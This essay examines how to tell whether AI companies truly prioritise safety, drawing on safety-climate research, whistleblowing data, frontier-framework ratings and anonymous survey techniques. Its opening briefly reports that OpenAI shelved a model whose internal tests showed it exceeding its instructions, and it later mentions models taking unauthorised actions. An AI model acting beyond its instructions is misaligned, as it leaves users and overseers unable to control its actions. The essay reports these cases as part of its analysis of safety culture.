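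OpenAI's decision to shelve that model is better evidence of a commitment to safety than the August pause, which followed a public scandal. A company indifferent to safety might also have shelved the model, for fear that customers would reject software that exceeds its instructions, or sue. But because the tests were internal and outsiders would have struggled to find the fault before the launch, such a company would also have been tempted to release the model with a warning or describe the problem as minor. How much better the evidence is depends on how long OpenAI keeps the model back, because it decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

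On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic's offer is somewhat better evidence of concern for safety, because it came first. Once one company has agreed, its rival looks bad if it refuses, so even leaders indifferent to safety would want to follow. Such leaders might also make the first offer, hoping to avoid stricter regulation.

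The terms of an evaluation arrangement matter more than who spoke first. A company can end the arrangement as easily as it can revise a policy if it chooses its evaluators, can dismiss them at short notice and can veto what they publish. Hiding a problem becomes much harder when evaluators can publish without permission and the company must explain any dismissal.

Fear of blame and concern about safety would lead to different behaviour when nobody is likely to find out. A company that only fears blame has no reason to fix a fault that outsiders will never trace to it, or to disclose a near miss that nobody else noticed. It also has less reason to be careful once it has sold its shares. If Anthropic or OpenAI delays an important model after its offering because of a danger that hasn't reached the news, the share-price explanation will be much less convincing.

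### Leaders who need their staff

Fear of losing staff could also lead a company to make sacrifices for safety. Some critics say that Anthropic's leaders have to appear to share their employees' values, because many of them joined to make AI safe and would leave if the company abandoned that aim. On this view, the leaders' essays, safety teams and occasional sacrifices are partly a way to keep talented people, and the leaders will abandon them whenever they seriously threaten the company's position.

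Suppose 200 researchers would resign if Anthropic openly stopped caring about safety, and replacing each would cost $10 million. Leaders who cared only about profit would then spend up to $2 billion on safety to keep those researchers.

Defenders reply that Anthropic has made decisions that were hard to justify commercially. It held back the first Claude, kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and refused two military uses of its models despite pressure from the Pentagon. The last is the strongest example, because it antagonised a government that could damage the company. Even some people who think AI companies' concern for safety is shallow have said the refusal made them think better of Anthropic.

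Critics can answer that the staff would have been furious if Anthropic had agreed. That may be true, but if an explanation fits every sacrifice a company could make, another sacrifice can't test it. A better test would be a decision in which safety and the staff's wishes conflict. Leaders might, for example, cancel a project that their researchers love and believe to be safe, or tell employees shortly before a share offering that a delay will make their shares worth less.

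If Coxon and the earlier OpenAI commenter are right that most OpenAI staff take catastrophe less seriously than Anthropic's do, OpenAI's leaders have less to gain inside the company by appearing worried. A sacrifice for safety there would therefore be better evidence about the leaders than the same sacrifice at Anthropic. A broken promise reflects worse on Anthropic's leaders than on OpenAI's, because Anthropic's leaders broke it even though their staff cared. OpenAI's leaders have also given way to their staff, most obviously in November 2023, but the staff were then demanding Altman's return.

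Whether leaders are sincere or afraid of their employees affects how long their restraint will last, though it may not matter to someone who only wants a dangerous launch delayed. Leaders who hold back because their researchers might resign have that reason only while those researchers are hard to replace. Both companies hope to automate much of their research, and if they succeed, a threat to resign will have less influence.

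## Which everyday behaviour reveals whether safety has priority?

An AI company rarely halts a large training run, but its employees see safety compete with deadlines every week. Suppose that two days before a launch, an engineer tells her supervisor that a test gave an odd result and that she needs two extra days to find out why. He can postpone the launch, or he can tell her to make a note and carry on. Either way, colleagues nearby learn what to expect if they ask for time to investigate a problem.

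Employees form a shared perception of how much priority safety really gets by watching what happens when it conflicts with output. Researchers who study factories, hospitals and building sites call this perception the safety climate. Their evidence comes from workplaces where the usual harm is an injury, so applying it to AI companies takes some guesswork.

### How a climate forms

The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980. Managers at the time tended to blame workers for poor safety, and *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety* credits Zohar with turning attention to what management could do about it. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan’s Hospitals* lists the eight things he measured, including training, managers' attitudes, the standing of the safety officer, the effect of the required pace of work, and whether safe conduct helps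 or harms a worker's promotion and social status.

According to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, an organisation's climate starts with individual experiences and becomes shared as people interact with their leaders and one another. Employees work out which behaviour the organisation expects and rewards. If it puts output first, they treat safety as secondary too, even if no manager has told them to.

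Employees learn much about a supervisor's priorities only when safety conflicts with output. A supervisor who approves every test in a quiet month would do so whatever his priorities. Suppose a supervisor who puts safety first chooses safety in 80% of conflicts, and one who puts output first chooses it in 40%. If an engineer initially thinks her supervisor is equally likely to be either kind, then sees him choose the deadline in three conflicts in a row, she should lower the probability that he puts safety first from 50% to under 4%. This assumes the three decisions were independent, and not all the result of one urgent contract.

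A company that promotes careful people improves its climate, although, as with other rewarded displays, careful conduct then becomes weaker evidence of commitment.

### Does the climate predict injuries?

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. Groups with better climates had fewer injuries. The correlation for an individual's perception of the climate was only about −0.14. Squared, these figures mean that the group's climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries, and the individual's perception for about 2%. *Multilevel Job Demands and Resources* cites this difference as a reason to measure climate across a whole organisation.

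Part of the difference may be statistical, because one employee's answer depends on her mood and manager as well as on the company, and averaging many answers removes much of that noise. Even so, the difference is a reason to be careful with accounts from single insiders, such as the OpenAI employee who thought most colleagues didn't consider extinction a serious danger.

Causation can also run from injuries to safety climate. A team that saw a colleague badly hurt last year will probably think worse of its managers this year. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the two directions by looking at which measurement came first. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. The climate still had some predictive power, and employees' views of whether management was committed to safety were the part that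 predicted injuries most reliably.

The best test would be to change the climate at some workplaces and compare their injuries with those elsewhere. *Effects of a Workplace Intervention Targeting Psychosocial Risk Factors* notes that few researchers have tested such changes, although at least three meta-analyses link climate to safety outcomes. It also cites an argument that supervisors' practices and communication determine the climate. If so, a company with a sincere chief executive can still have a poor climate, because her middle managers are the ones who refuse the two days.

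AI companies don't have even a correlation between safety climate and accidents. A factory can compare its safety climate with hundreds of injuries, but the disasters that most worry people at AI companies have not happened. An AI company could instead compare its climate with smaller events, such as a model taking an unauthorised action, but nobody knows how well those predict the larger ones.

### Rules and mistakes

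A supervisor who insists on the rules can make people afraid to admit breaking one. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012) studied this problem in *Behavioral Integrity for Safety*, a survey of 54 nursing teams. They asked whether head nurses' actions on safety matched their words, how much priority the team gave to safety, and whether its members felt able to speak up about mistakes.

Where head nurses' actions matched their words, teams gave safety more priority and felt freer to speak up. Nurses in teams that gave safety more priority reported fewer treatment errors to the head nurse, presumably because they made fewer, while those in teams that felt freer to speak up reported more. The link between priority and fewer reported errors was stronger where people felt free to speak up, as one would expect if reports reflect real errors only when people are honest about them.

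The study can't prove that the head nurses' behaviour caused any of this, since a well-functioning team may make its leader look consistent. But it shows why a manager can't judge how careful a team is from its error count alone. Suppose one AI team reports four testing mistakes in a quarter and another reports twelve. The first team may be more careful, or its members may be more afraid to report mistakes.

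### When low numbers are bad news

Low injury counts, which employers often treat as proof of safety, can reflect underreporting. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with insurance records. Contractors with a poor safety climate had omitted 81% of reportable injuries from their logs, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

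At those rates, a contractor with a poor safety climate would log 19 of its 100 injuries, while one with a good climate would log about 21 of its 40. If the two were the same size, a customer who chose the one with fewer logged injuries would be choosing the one where workers were hurt two and a half times as often.

Bonuses for low incident counts give people another reason to keep quiet. In 2012 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration warned employers about schemes that reward a team if none of its members gets hurt. Suppose each of 20 workers will receive $500 if the team reports no injuries this quarter. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs his colleagues $9,500, so they may discourage him from reporting it even if no manager asks them to. An AI company that paid its teams for a quarter without safety incidents would create the same pressure, and its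 staff could give in to it more easily, because an engineer can delete a log more easily than a builder can hide a serious injury.

An accurate count can also measure the wrong danger. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker then reviewed BP's five US refineries. It reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Handrails and gloves prevent many injuries, but they don't control the pressure in a tank. The panel also surveyed the workforce and concluded that management at some of the refineries had not established an open and trusting relationship with workers.

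An AI company could make BP's mistake by counting how rarely its chatbot gives offensive answers and concluding that it has its most capable models under control. Preventing offensive answers and controlling capable models both matter, but different teams work on them, and progress on one is poor evidence about the other.

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" over safety between senior management and the rest of the organisation. Boeing had reporting channels and a policy against retaliation, but employees doubted that the channels would protect them.

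In both cases the executives could have been sincere. They relied on statistics and policies that looked good, while people lower down knew what happened to someone who stopped work. A large difference between what executives and staff report is therefore a warning even if the average opinion is favourable, because it suggests that bad news isn't reaching the people who could act on it.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

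*How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice* finds that employees are more willing to talk about safety where the safety climate is good. So the number of warnings at a company depends on both how many problems it has and how willing people are to mention them. Suppose one lab has 100 problems and its staff report 60% of them, while another has 200 and its staff report 10%. The safer lab receives 60 reports and the more dangerous one receives 20.

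For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through a hotline provider. Companies whose employees used the system more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. Stubben and Welch wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that a company that used its system one standard deviation more than average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20% less in settlements over three years.

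These figures don't show that reports prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage complaints and give people less reason to sue. Many hotline reports also concern personnel disputes and other matters that have little to do with dangerous technology. The relationship can't hold for every increase in reports, because a company will also receive many when something has just gone badly wrong. The finding is mainly evidence against assuming that a company with few complaints must be healthy.

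Engineers may report few problems because there are few or because they are unwilling to report them. To tell which, a company needs to find some problems another way. Suppose outside testers discover ten serious faults in a model at each of two labs. Engineers had already reported eight of the ten at the first lab, but only two at the second. The second lab's engineers either missed the other eight or kept quiet about them, and its leaders have good reason to find out which.

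### What to look at in an AI company

An employee or a well-placed outsider could look first at whether managers who delay a launch still get promoted. Colleagues can see what happens to these managers, and Zohar included the effect of safe conduct on promotion in his original measure. But a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose a lab promotes a fifth of its managers each year, but only one of the ten who delayed a launch. If delays made no difference, there would still be a 38% chance of a result at least that bad. If only five of 50 such managers were promoted over several years, the chance would be about 5%.

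The most informative behaviour is how a company treats managers whose launch delays turned out to be unnecessary. Any company can praise someone who stopped a launch and found a serious fault. If one worry in ten is justified, though, a careful manager who delays a launch will usually find nothing. If the lost week then counts against her in her next performance review, her colleagues will learn to delay only when they are already sure, which is often too late.

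Another sign is whether anyone ever uses the power to stop a model's development or release. Written procedures for this are common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary account. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management's decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

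If nobody has used the power to stop a launch, that power may be a sham or may not have been needed. The number of launches helps to tell which. Suppose a company that puts safety first stops 10% of its launches, and one that puts output first stops 1%. Someone who thinks the two kinds of company equally likely should lower the probability that safety comes first from 50% to only 43% after three launches without a stop, but to about 13% after twenty. The inference is weaker if engineers fix problems early, before anyone has to stop a launch. Small stops that never reach the news are better evidence than the company-wide pauses of 2026, because those followed public incidents.

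The timing of tests matters too. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it completed outside testing of its model only after a period of broad internal use. Tests completed after that use can't prevent any harm it has already caused.

How quickly managers answer a safety concern also shows its priority, but only when compared with how quickly they handle other business. If a lab takes three weeks to answer a safety warning and two hours to answer a complaint from a large customer, its staff can see that the customer comes first. A lab that takes three days to answer each may just be slow. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to people who report a danger through the internal anonymous channel.

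Finally, how a company treats people who raise concerns can show whether safety has priority, but the best-known cases are often hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute lists the case of an executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination as the reason, and outsiders can't tell what part her opposition played. A DeepMind engineer claims that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, but Google disputes his claim. A Google sales employee alleged that the company retaliated after she reported a manager, but a London judge dismissed all her claims.

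Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The book wasn't about AI safety, but Meta employees can reasonably consider what happened to her when deciding whether to speak about any subject.

If a company dismisses someone who raised a safety concern, colleagues will draw conclusions even when the company had a good reason that it can't disclose. The company would therefore do better to compare the pay, ratings and departures of everyone who raised a serious concern with those of similar colleagues over the next two years, because dozens of cases would reveal more than one disputed dismissal.

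### What outside assessments measure

Outsiders rarely see such records, so they grade what companies publish or tell them. The Future of Life Institute examined nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute scored every company's arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 points, and gave 0 where it found no information.

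| Company | Overall | Channels for reporting | Investigating reports | Checking that the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The companies did best on how to file a report and worst on what happens afterwards. Only OpenAI scored any points for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. No company scored any for watching for retaliation during the year after an investigation. None scored any for regularly measuring results that would show an employee whether a channel is worth using, such as how long investigations take and whether people who report suffer for it.

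Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap in December 2025. Eight of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less for risk culture, meaning how a company builds attention to risk into daily work. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because it promised safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of danger. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for encouraging people to speak up, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and most of the others scored 10% or less. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

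The ratings of xAI and OpenAI depended heavily on which documents the assessor read. xAI did well with Stelling and colleagues because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers, but badly with the Future of Life Institute, which looked for the details of a working system and found few. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 25% for speaking up because its framework didn't promise to protect people from retaliation. OpenAI's separate whistleblowing policy did, and the institute gave that full marks.

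Neither assessment can establish what happens when an engineer asks for two days. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment existed, without testing its quality or whether the company kept it. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised in its framework. The Future of Life Institute collected news of alleged retaliation as well as policies, and its reviewers concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. But the institute could not verify what companies told it, and it acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

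A lack of news reports, like a low injury count, may mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were too frightened to speak up. The institute found no public cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. The institute also treats a scarcity of leaks as a sign that a company deals with concerns internally, but a company whose staff are afraid to speak up would have few leaks too.

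Companies could publish much better evidence without naming anyone. According to the institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are among the large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, and some companies like these publish annual statistics. An AI company could also publish the number of reports that led it to change or delay a model.

### Which indicators survive being watched

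Managers who know they are judged on a number have a reason to improve it in the easiest way, as with any rewarded display. Some indicators have versions that are harder to fake.

| What an observer counts | A cheap way to improve it | A version that is harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | Discourage people from reporting them | Reported incidents compared with independent records, such as automatic logs |
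| Concerns raised | Ask staff to file trivial ones | The share of serious faults, however discovered, that staff had reported earlier |
| Speed of reply | Send automatic acknowledgements | Time until someone fixed the fault or explained in writing why not |
| Launches delayed | Announce an unrealistic date, then postpone it | Delays that cost the company revenue it had expected |
| Promotions after a delay | Promote one well-known person | The careers of everyone who caused a delay, including those who found nothing |

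Evidence that safety has priority is harder to fake when it comes from records the manager doesn't control, or from decisions that are expensive whatever the motive. Probst and her colleagues could detect the missing injuries because the insurance records existed for another purpose. An AI company could likewise pick ten past launches at random and reconstruct who raised doubts, when, and what followed. Managers couldn't prepare only those launches because they wouldn't know which ones would be picked.

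A determined person could game any of these versions. For example, staff could raise the share of faults reported in advance by reporting every conceivable fault, so an observer would also have to count false alarms. But too strict a limit on false alarms would again discourage staff from reporting real faults, which is the problem the measure was meant to detect.

Even the harder versions mainly show what managers do while someone is recording their decisions. Small conflicts are also limited evidence about large ones, since a supervisor who always grants a two-day delay may refuse a two-month one. The record therefore needs to include what the company lost by each delay, as well as how often managers agreed to one.

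## How can staff be asked so that conforming does not pay?

Company records show how managers handled past conflicts between safety and output, but not what staff think about the next one. Leaders can ask them, but if the survey carries names, an engineer will probably answer much as she speaks in a launch meeting, mindful of who will hear. In Braghieri's experiment, students' answers were less accurate predictors of what they did with their money when there was even a hint that fellow students might see those answers.

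Leaving names off a survey is often not enough to make it anonymous. A company of 1,000 people might ask staff for their team (one of 50), pay grade (one of five) and length of service (one of four bands). That gives 1,000 possible combinations, or one person per combination on average, so a manager who knows the team could often work out who gave which answers.

Totals can also reveal individual answers. If five of a department's 12 members say they would be afraid to delay a launch, and so do four of its 11 engineers, the one remaining member, a designer, must have said so too. If all six members of a team give the same answer, their manager knows how each of them answered. A company can refuse to report on groups smaller than ten, but that doesn't help when a larger group is unanimous or when two groups differ by one person.

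Staff also have to believe the promise of anonymity. If the personnel department sends each employee a personal link so it can remind those who haven't replied, a cautious employee will assume the department can also see her answers, and will write what she thinks her manager wants to read.

### Disguising answers with a die

*Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) recounts that the statistician Warner introduced randomised response in 1965 to get round this problem. Each person uses chance to disguise her answer, and the researcher then removes the effect of chance from the total.

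Suppose a company asks 300 engineers whether, in the past year, they approved a release that they thought needed more testing. Each engineer privately rolls a die. She answers "yes" if she rolls a one, "no" if she rolls a six, and truthfully otherwise. Anyone who learns that she said yes can't be sure she approved such a release, because she may have rolled a one.

If 40% of the engineers say yes, the calculation is:

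true share = (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 35%

About 50 of the 120 yeses came from people who rolled a one, so about 70 came from the roughly 200 who answered truthfully.

Using the die makes the estimate less precise, because a third of the answers contain no information about the engineers. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 if all 300 engineers had truthfully answered a direct question. The company would need about 710 engineers to reach that lower figure with the die.

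Even then the protection is only partial. An engineer who has approved such a release will say yes five times in six, and one who hasn't will say yes one time in six, so a yes is five times as likely from someone who has. A manager who saw her yes could raise the probability that she had approved one from 35% to about 73%. The company could protect her better by having people answer truthfully only if they roll a three or a four, and say "yes" on a lower roll and "no" on a higher one. A yes would then be only twice as likely from someone who had approved a release, and the probability would rise only to about 52%, but the standard error would double to 8.6 points. Statisticians have studied this conflict between privacy and precision since 1976.

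The method also depends on people following an odd instruction. An engineer who has done nothing wrong may not want to say yes just because she rolled a one. If half of the 50 people who rolled a one said no, the yeses would fall from 120 to 95 and the estimate from 35% to 22.5%.

### Hiding an answer in a list

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides the staff into two groups and asks everyone how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list might contain four harmless statements, such as "I travelled for work this month". The other group's list would contain the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences".

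If the first group reports 2.00 true statements on average and the second reports 2.35, the difference suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 35% of staff. An employee's count reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her only if all five statements are, so the harmless ones should rarely all be true of the same person.

This method needs many more respondents than the die. If individual counts typically differ from their average by about 1, two groups of 150 give a standard error of about 11.5 percentage points. To match the precision of asking 300 people directly, the company would need to survey nearly 5,300 employees, almost everyone Trask counted at Anthropic.

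*Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) finds 20 economics articles since 2010 that used list experiments, but warns that such experiments are likely to fail. The standard calculation assumes that people don't deliberately miscount, but they may. The paper proposes a variant that uses at least three harmless questions to estimate how often people misreport.

### Do the disguises work?

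Researchers can check these methods only where they know the truth from another source. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) asked people, either directly or by an indirect method, how they had voted in a 2011 Mississippi referendum on an anti-abortion measure. They then compared the estimates with the official result. According to a summary by the textbook website PoliSciData, the indirect methods all came closer than direct questions, and randomised response was among the least biased.

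Höglinger and Jann (2018) later tested the method with the die in *More is not always better*. They had 6,505 people recruited online play dice games in which they could cheat, asked them whether they had, and compared each person's answer with what that person had done. Misreporting was no lower with the method's forced yeses and noes than with a direct question.

Höglinger and Jann also tested a newer version, the crosswise model, in which nobody has to give a false answer. Respondents see a sensitive statement and another whose frequency is known, such as "my mother was born in January or February", and report only whether exactly one of the two is true. In the researchers' test, more cheaters admitted cheating under this method, but more people who hadn't cheated also said they had.

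One possible reason for these false admissions is that confused people answer at random, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the true share is 5% and a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 14%. In many studies, researchers have assumed that the method producing the highest estimate of bad behaviour is the most accurate, so they would mistake this confusion for honesty.

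Three studies by psychologists in Düsseldorf are more encouraging. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 university students about a traffic offence and told some of them to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted answers to a direct question but not the estimates from the crosswise model. A company where managers admire worry has a similar problem. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020), in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity*, found that fuller instructions and a check on understanding reduced false admissions among highly educated people, who make up most of an AI company's technical staff. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, concluded that random answers could not explain the method's good results.

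None of these studies surveyed employees about their employer. A company that wants to disguise individual answers could ask a random half of its staff directly and the other half through the crosswise model. If the estimates match, the direct question was probably good enough. If they differ, the cause could be fear or confusion, and the check on understanding would help to tell which.

### Asking people to predict their colleagues

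Disguises reduce the risk of honesty, but they don't reward it. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring rule that does, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

If 60% of engineers say they want to delay a launch and the average prediction was 30%, everyone who answered "delay" scores 0.69. Those who answered "launch" score −0.56, because 40% gave that answer and the average prediction was 70%. Respondents earn further points for predicting accurately.

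The rule favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. Suppose a lab could be worried, with 70% of staff wanting a delay, or relaxed, with only 30% wanting one, and staff begin by thinking these equally likely. An engineer who wants a delay should then consider it 70% likely that her lab is worried, and predict that 58% of her colleagues agree with her. One who wants to launch predicts that only 42% want a delay. If everyone answers honestly, the average prediction lies between 42% and 58%, so "delay" is more common than predicted in a worried lab and less common in a relaxed one. Her scores would be:

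| Her answer | Score if the lab is worried | Score if the lab is relaxed | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delay" | 0.28 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| "Launch" | −0.43 | 0.28 | −0.22 |

She does better by telling the truth, even if she suspects that she is in the minority. (Prelec's rule uses the geometric average of the predictions, as these figures do.)

Prelec proved that each person can expect the best score by answering honestly if the others do too. The proof also requires a large group whose members start with similar assumptions. At a company, an engineer could gain far more from her manager's approval than from a good score, so the survey would still have to be anonymous. But paying the winners requires a record of who they were. An outside firm could keep that record, but staff would have to trust the firm.

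The predictions are useful even if nobody scores them. Where there is pluralistic ignorance, people's own answers will differ sharply from their predictions of others' answers. In the earlier example of a lab where 60 of 100 engineers were worried but only ten said so, 60% would report being worried and the average prediction would be near 10%. In the lab where 60 people were pretending to be worried, 20% would report being worried and the average prediction would be near 80%. Leaders could announce either result, for the reasons given earlier. They could also ask their executives for predictions to see how well the executives know their staff.

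A gap can have more mundane causes, such as engineers who know only their own team. Giving a prediction also carries some risk, because in Prelec's model an engineer who predicts 58% reveals that she wants a delay.

### Betting on the launch

Another way to reward honesty is to pay people for correct forecasts. In an internal forecasting market, staff might trade contracts that pay $1 if outside testers find a serious fault in a model by 1 December. If a contract costs 30 cents and an engineer thinks the chance of a fault is 60%, she can expect to gain 30 cents on each one she buys. Her purchases push the price up, so the price gives leaders a rough estimate of the risk. Her profit doesn't depend on whether her manager likes the forecast, provided he can't see her trades.

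The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied markets of this kind at Google, Ford and a third company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). The prices were more accurate than forecasts by the companies' own experts, with mean squared error up to 25% lower. But prices at Google overstated the chance of good outcomes for the company, which would be a dangerous bias in a market about safety.

Staff can't usefully bet on some of the events that matter most, because nobody would collect winnings after a catastrophe. Bets on smaller events have problems too. An engineer who has bet that a model has a fault gains by leaving it there. And if a high price alarms the leaders, they may delay the launch and fix the fault before the testers arrive, so the people who were right lose their money. The company can avoid that loss by cancelling every bet if it changes the launch date. The price is then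 an estimate of the risk of launching on time.

A market also measures only beliefs. An engineer can make money from her correct forecast of a fault and still vote to launch.

### Interviewers, leavers and anonymous reviews

An outside interviewer can find out why people think what they do, and may hear things that staff tell only one another. Huamani, who spoke to a dozen employees across several companies, reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". But readers can't check which remarks an interviewer left out, and they learn little about how common a view is unless she chose the people at random.

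Departing employees have less to fear from their managers. They may still need a reference or hold shares in the company, and some have signed agreements not to criticise it, so an outsider might learn more by calling them six months later. People who leave also differ from those who stay. Suppose ten of 100 employees leave and six of them raise concerns about safety in their exit interviews, while 18 of the 90 who stay have the same concerns. Someone relying on the exit interviews would conclude that 60% of staff are concerned, when the figure is 24%.

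Anonymous reviews on public websites come from both groups. In "Tone at the Bottom", Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang used the text of employees' Glassdoor reviews to build measures of the risk of corporate misconduct. These measures helped to predict violations even when the analysis accounted for a company's performance, industry, past violations and press coverage. Employees evidently knew things about their companies that outsiders could not easily learn elsewhere.

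AI companies have too short a record of known violations for anyone to build such a measure from their reviews alone. Words that predict wage violations at a retailer may not predict skipped tests at an AI lab. Reviews are also easy to manipulate, because a company can encourage its happiest employees to write them. They may be most useful for suggesting questions, for instance when several reviewers from one office complain about the same manager.

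### What surveys of AI company staff exist

Several organisations have asked AI companies' staff about safety, but mostly in ways that attract people who already have views they want to share. The best-known example is a report that the US State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, which spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo gives that total but doesn't say how many worked at the four companies.

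One employee described a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that didn't want to slow down, and another worried that their lab couldn't contain a human-level AI system. The report named neither the speakers nor their employers. That protected the speakers, but readers couldn't tell whether the complaints came from one company or four.

Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Researchers with such doubts were probably the most likely to come forward, so the report is good evidence that serious private concerns existed in early 2024, but not of how common they were. Harris also said that many of these researchers feared losing influence over future decisions if they spoke publicly, which is a reason to expect private interviews to reveal more than letters do.

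In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had released 12 of its 22 interviews. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. People who speak on film under their own names are also making a display, so we can't learn from these interviews what staff would say if nobody were watching.

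*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers in a Movchan Agency survey said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

The 82% is less alarming than it looks. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it includes someone who let an exaggerated sales figure pass. It also counts anyone who has ever kept quiet. An engineer who had ten concerns and an 84% chance of voicing each would have about an 83% chance of keeping quiet at least once and about a 49% chance of doing so more than once. Those figures are close to Movchan's, although this engineer speaks up most of the time. "AI workers" may also include many people outside the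 companies that build the most advanced models.

Surveys of AI researchers in general are larger, but they don't measure the views of staff at these companies, since most researchers work elsewhere. SMARTmania also describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,489 respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18%, that AI would cause human extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. Only about a tenth of the people approached replied. At that response rate, if 60% of respondents to a survey were worried, the share among everyone approached could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

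In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. A University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 researchers, described in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, found less alarm, based partly on answers to an open question. People answer open questions with whatever comes to mind first. A researcher might name misinformation in response to one, then put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number, so these surveys don't necessarily contradict each other.

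AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed a survey for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The questions, which it developed with Coventry University, cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. AIWI also promises not to rank companies, which removes one reason to exaggerate, because an employee's answers can't help or hurt her employer.

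AIWI's main difficulty is confirming that anonymous respondents work at these companies. It asks about details only insiders would know and checks for inconsistent answers. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", yet tells respondents on the same page that it collects no metadata. The monitoring may cover only harmless data, such as how long someone takes, but an employee who is afraid of being identified could easily abandon the survey on reading this.

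Outsiders can also meet resistance from employers. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels. The Future of Life Institute directed its questions to the companies rather than their staff.

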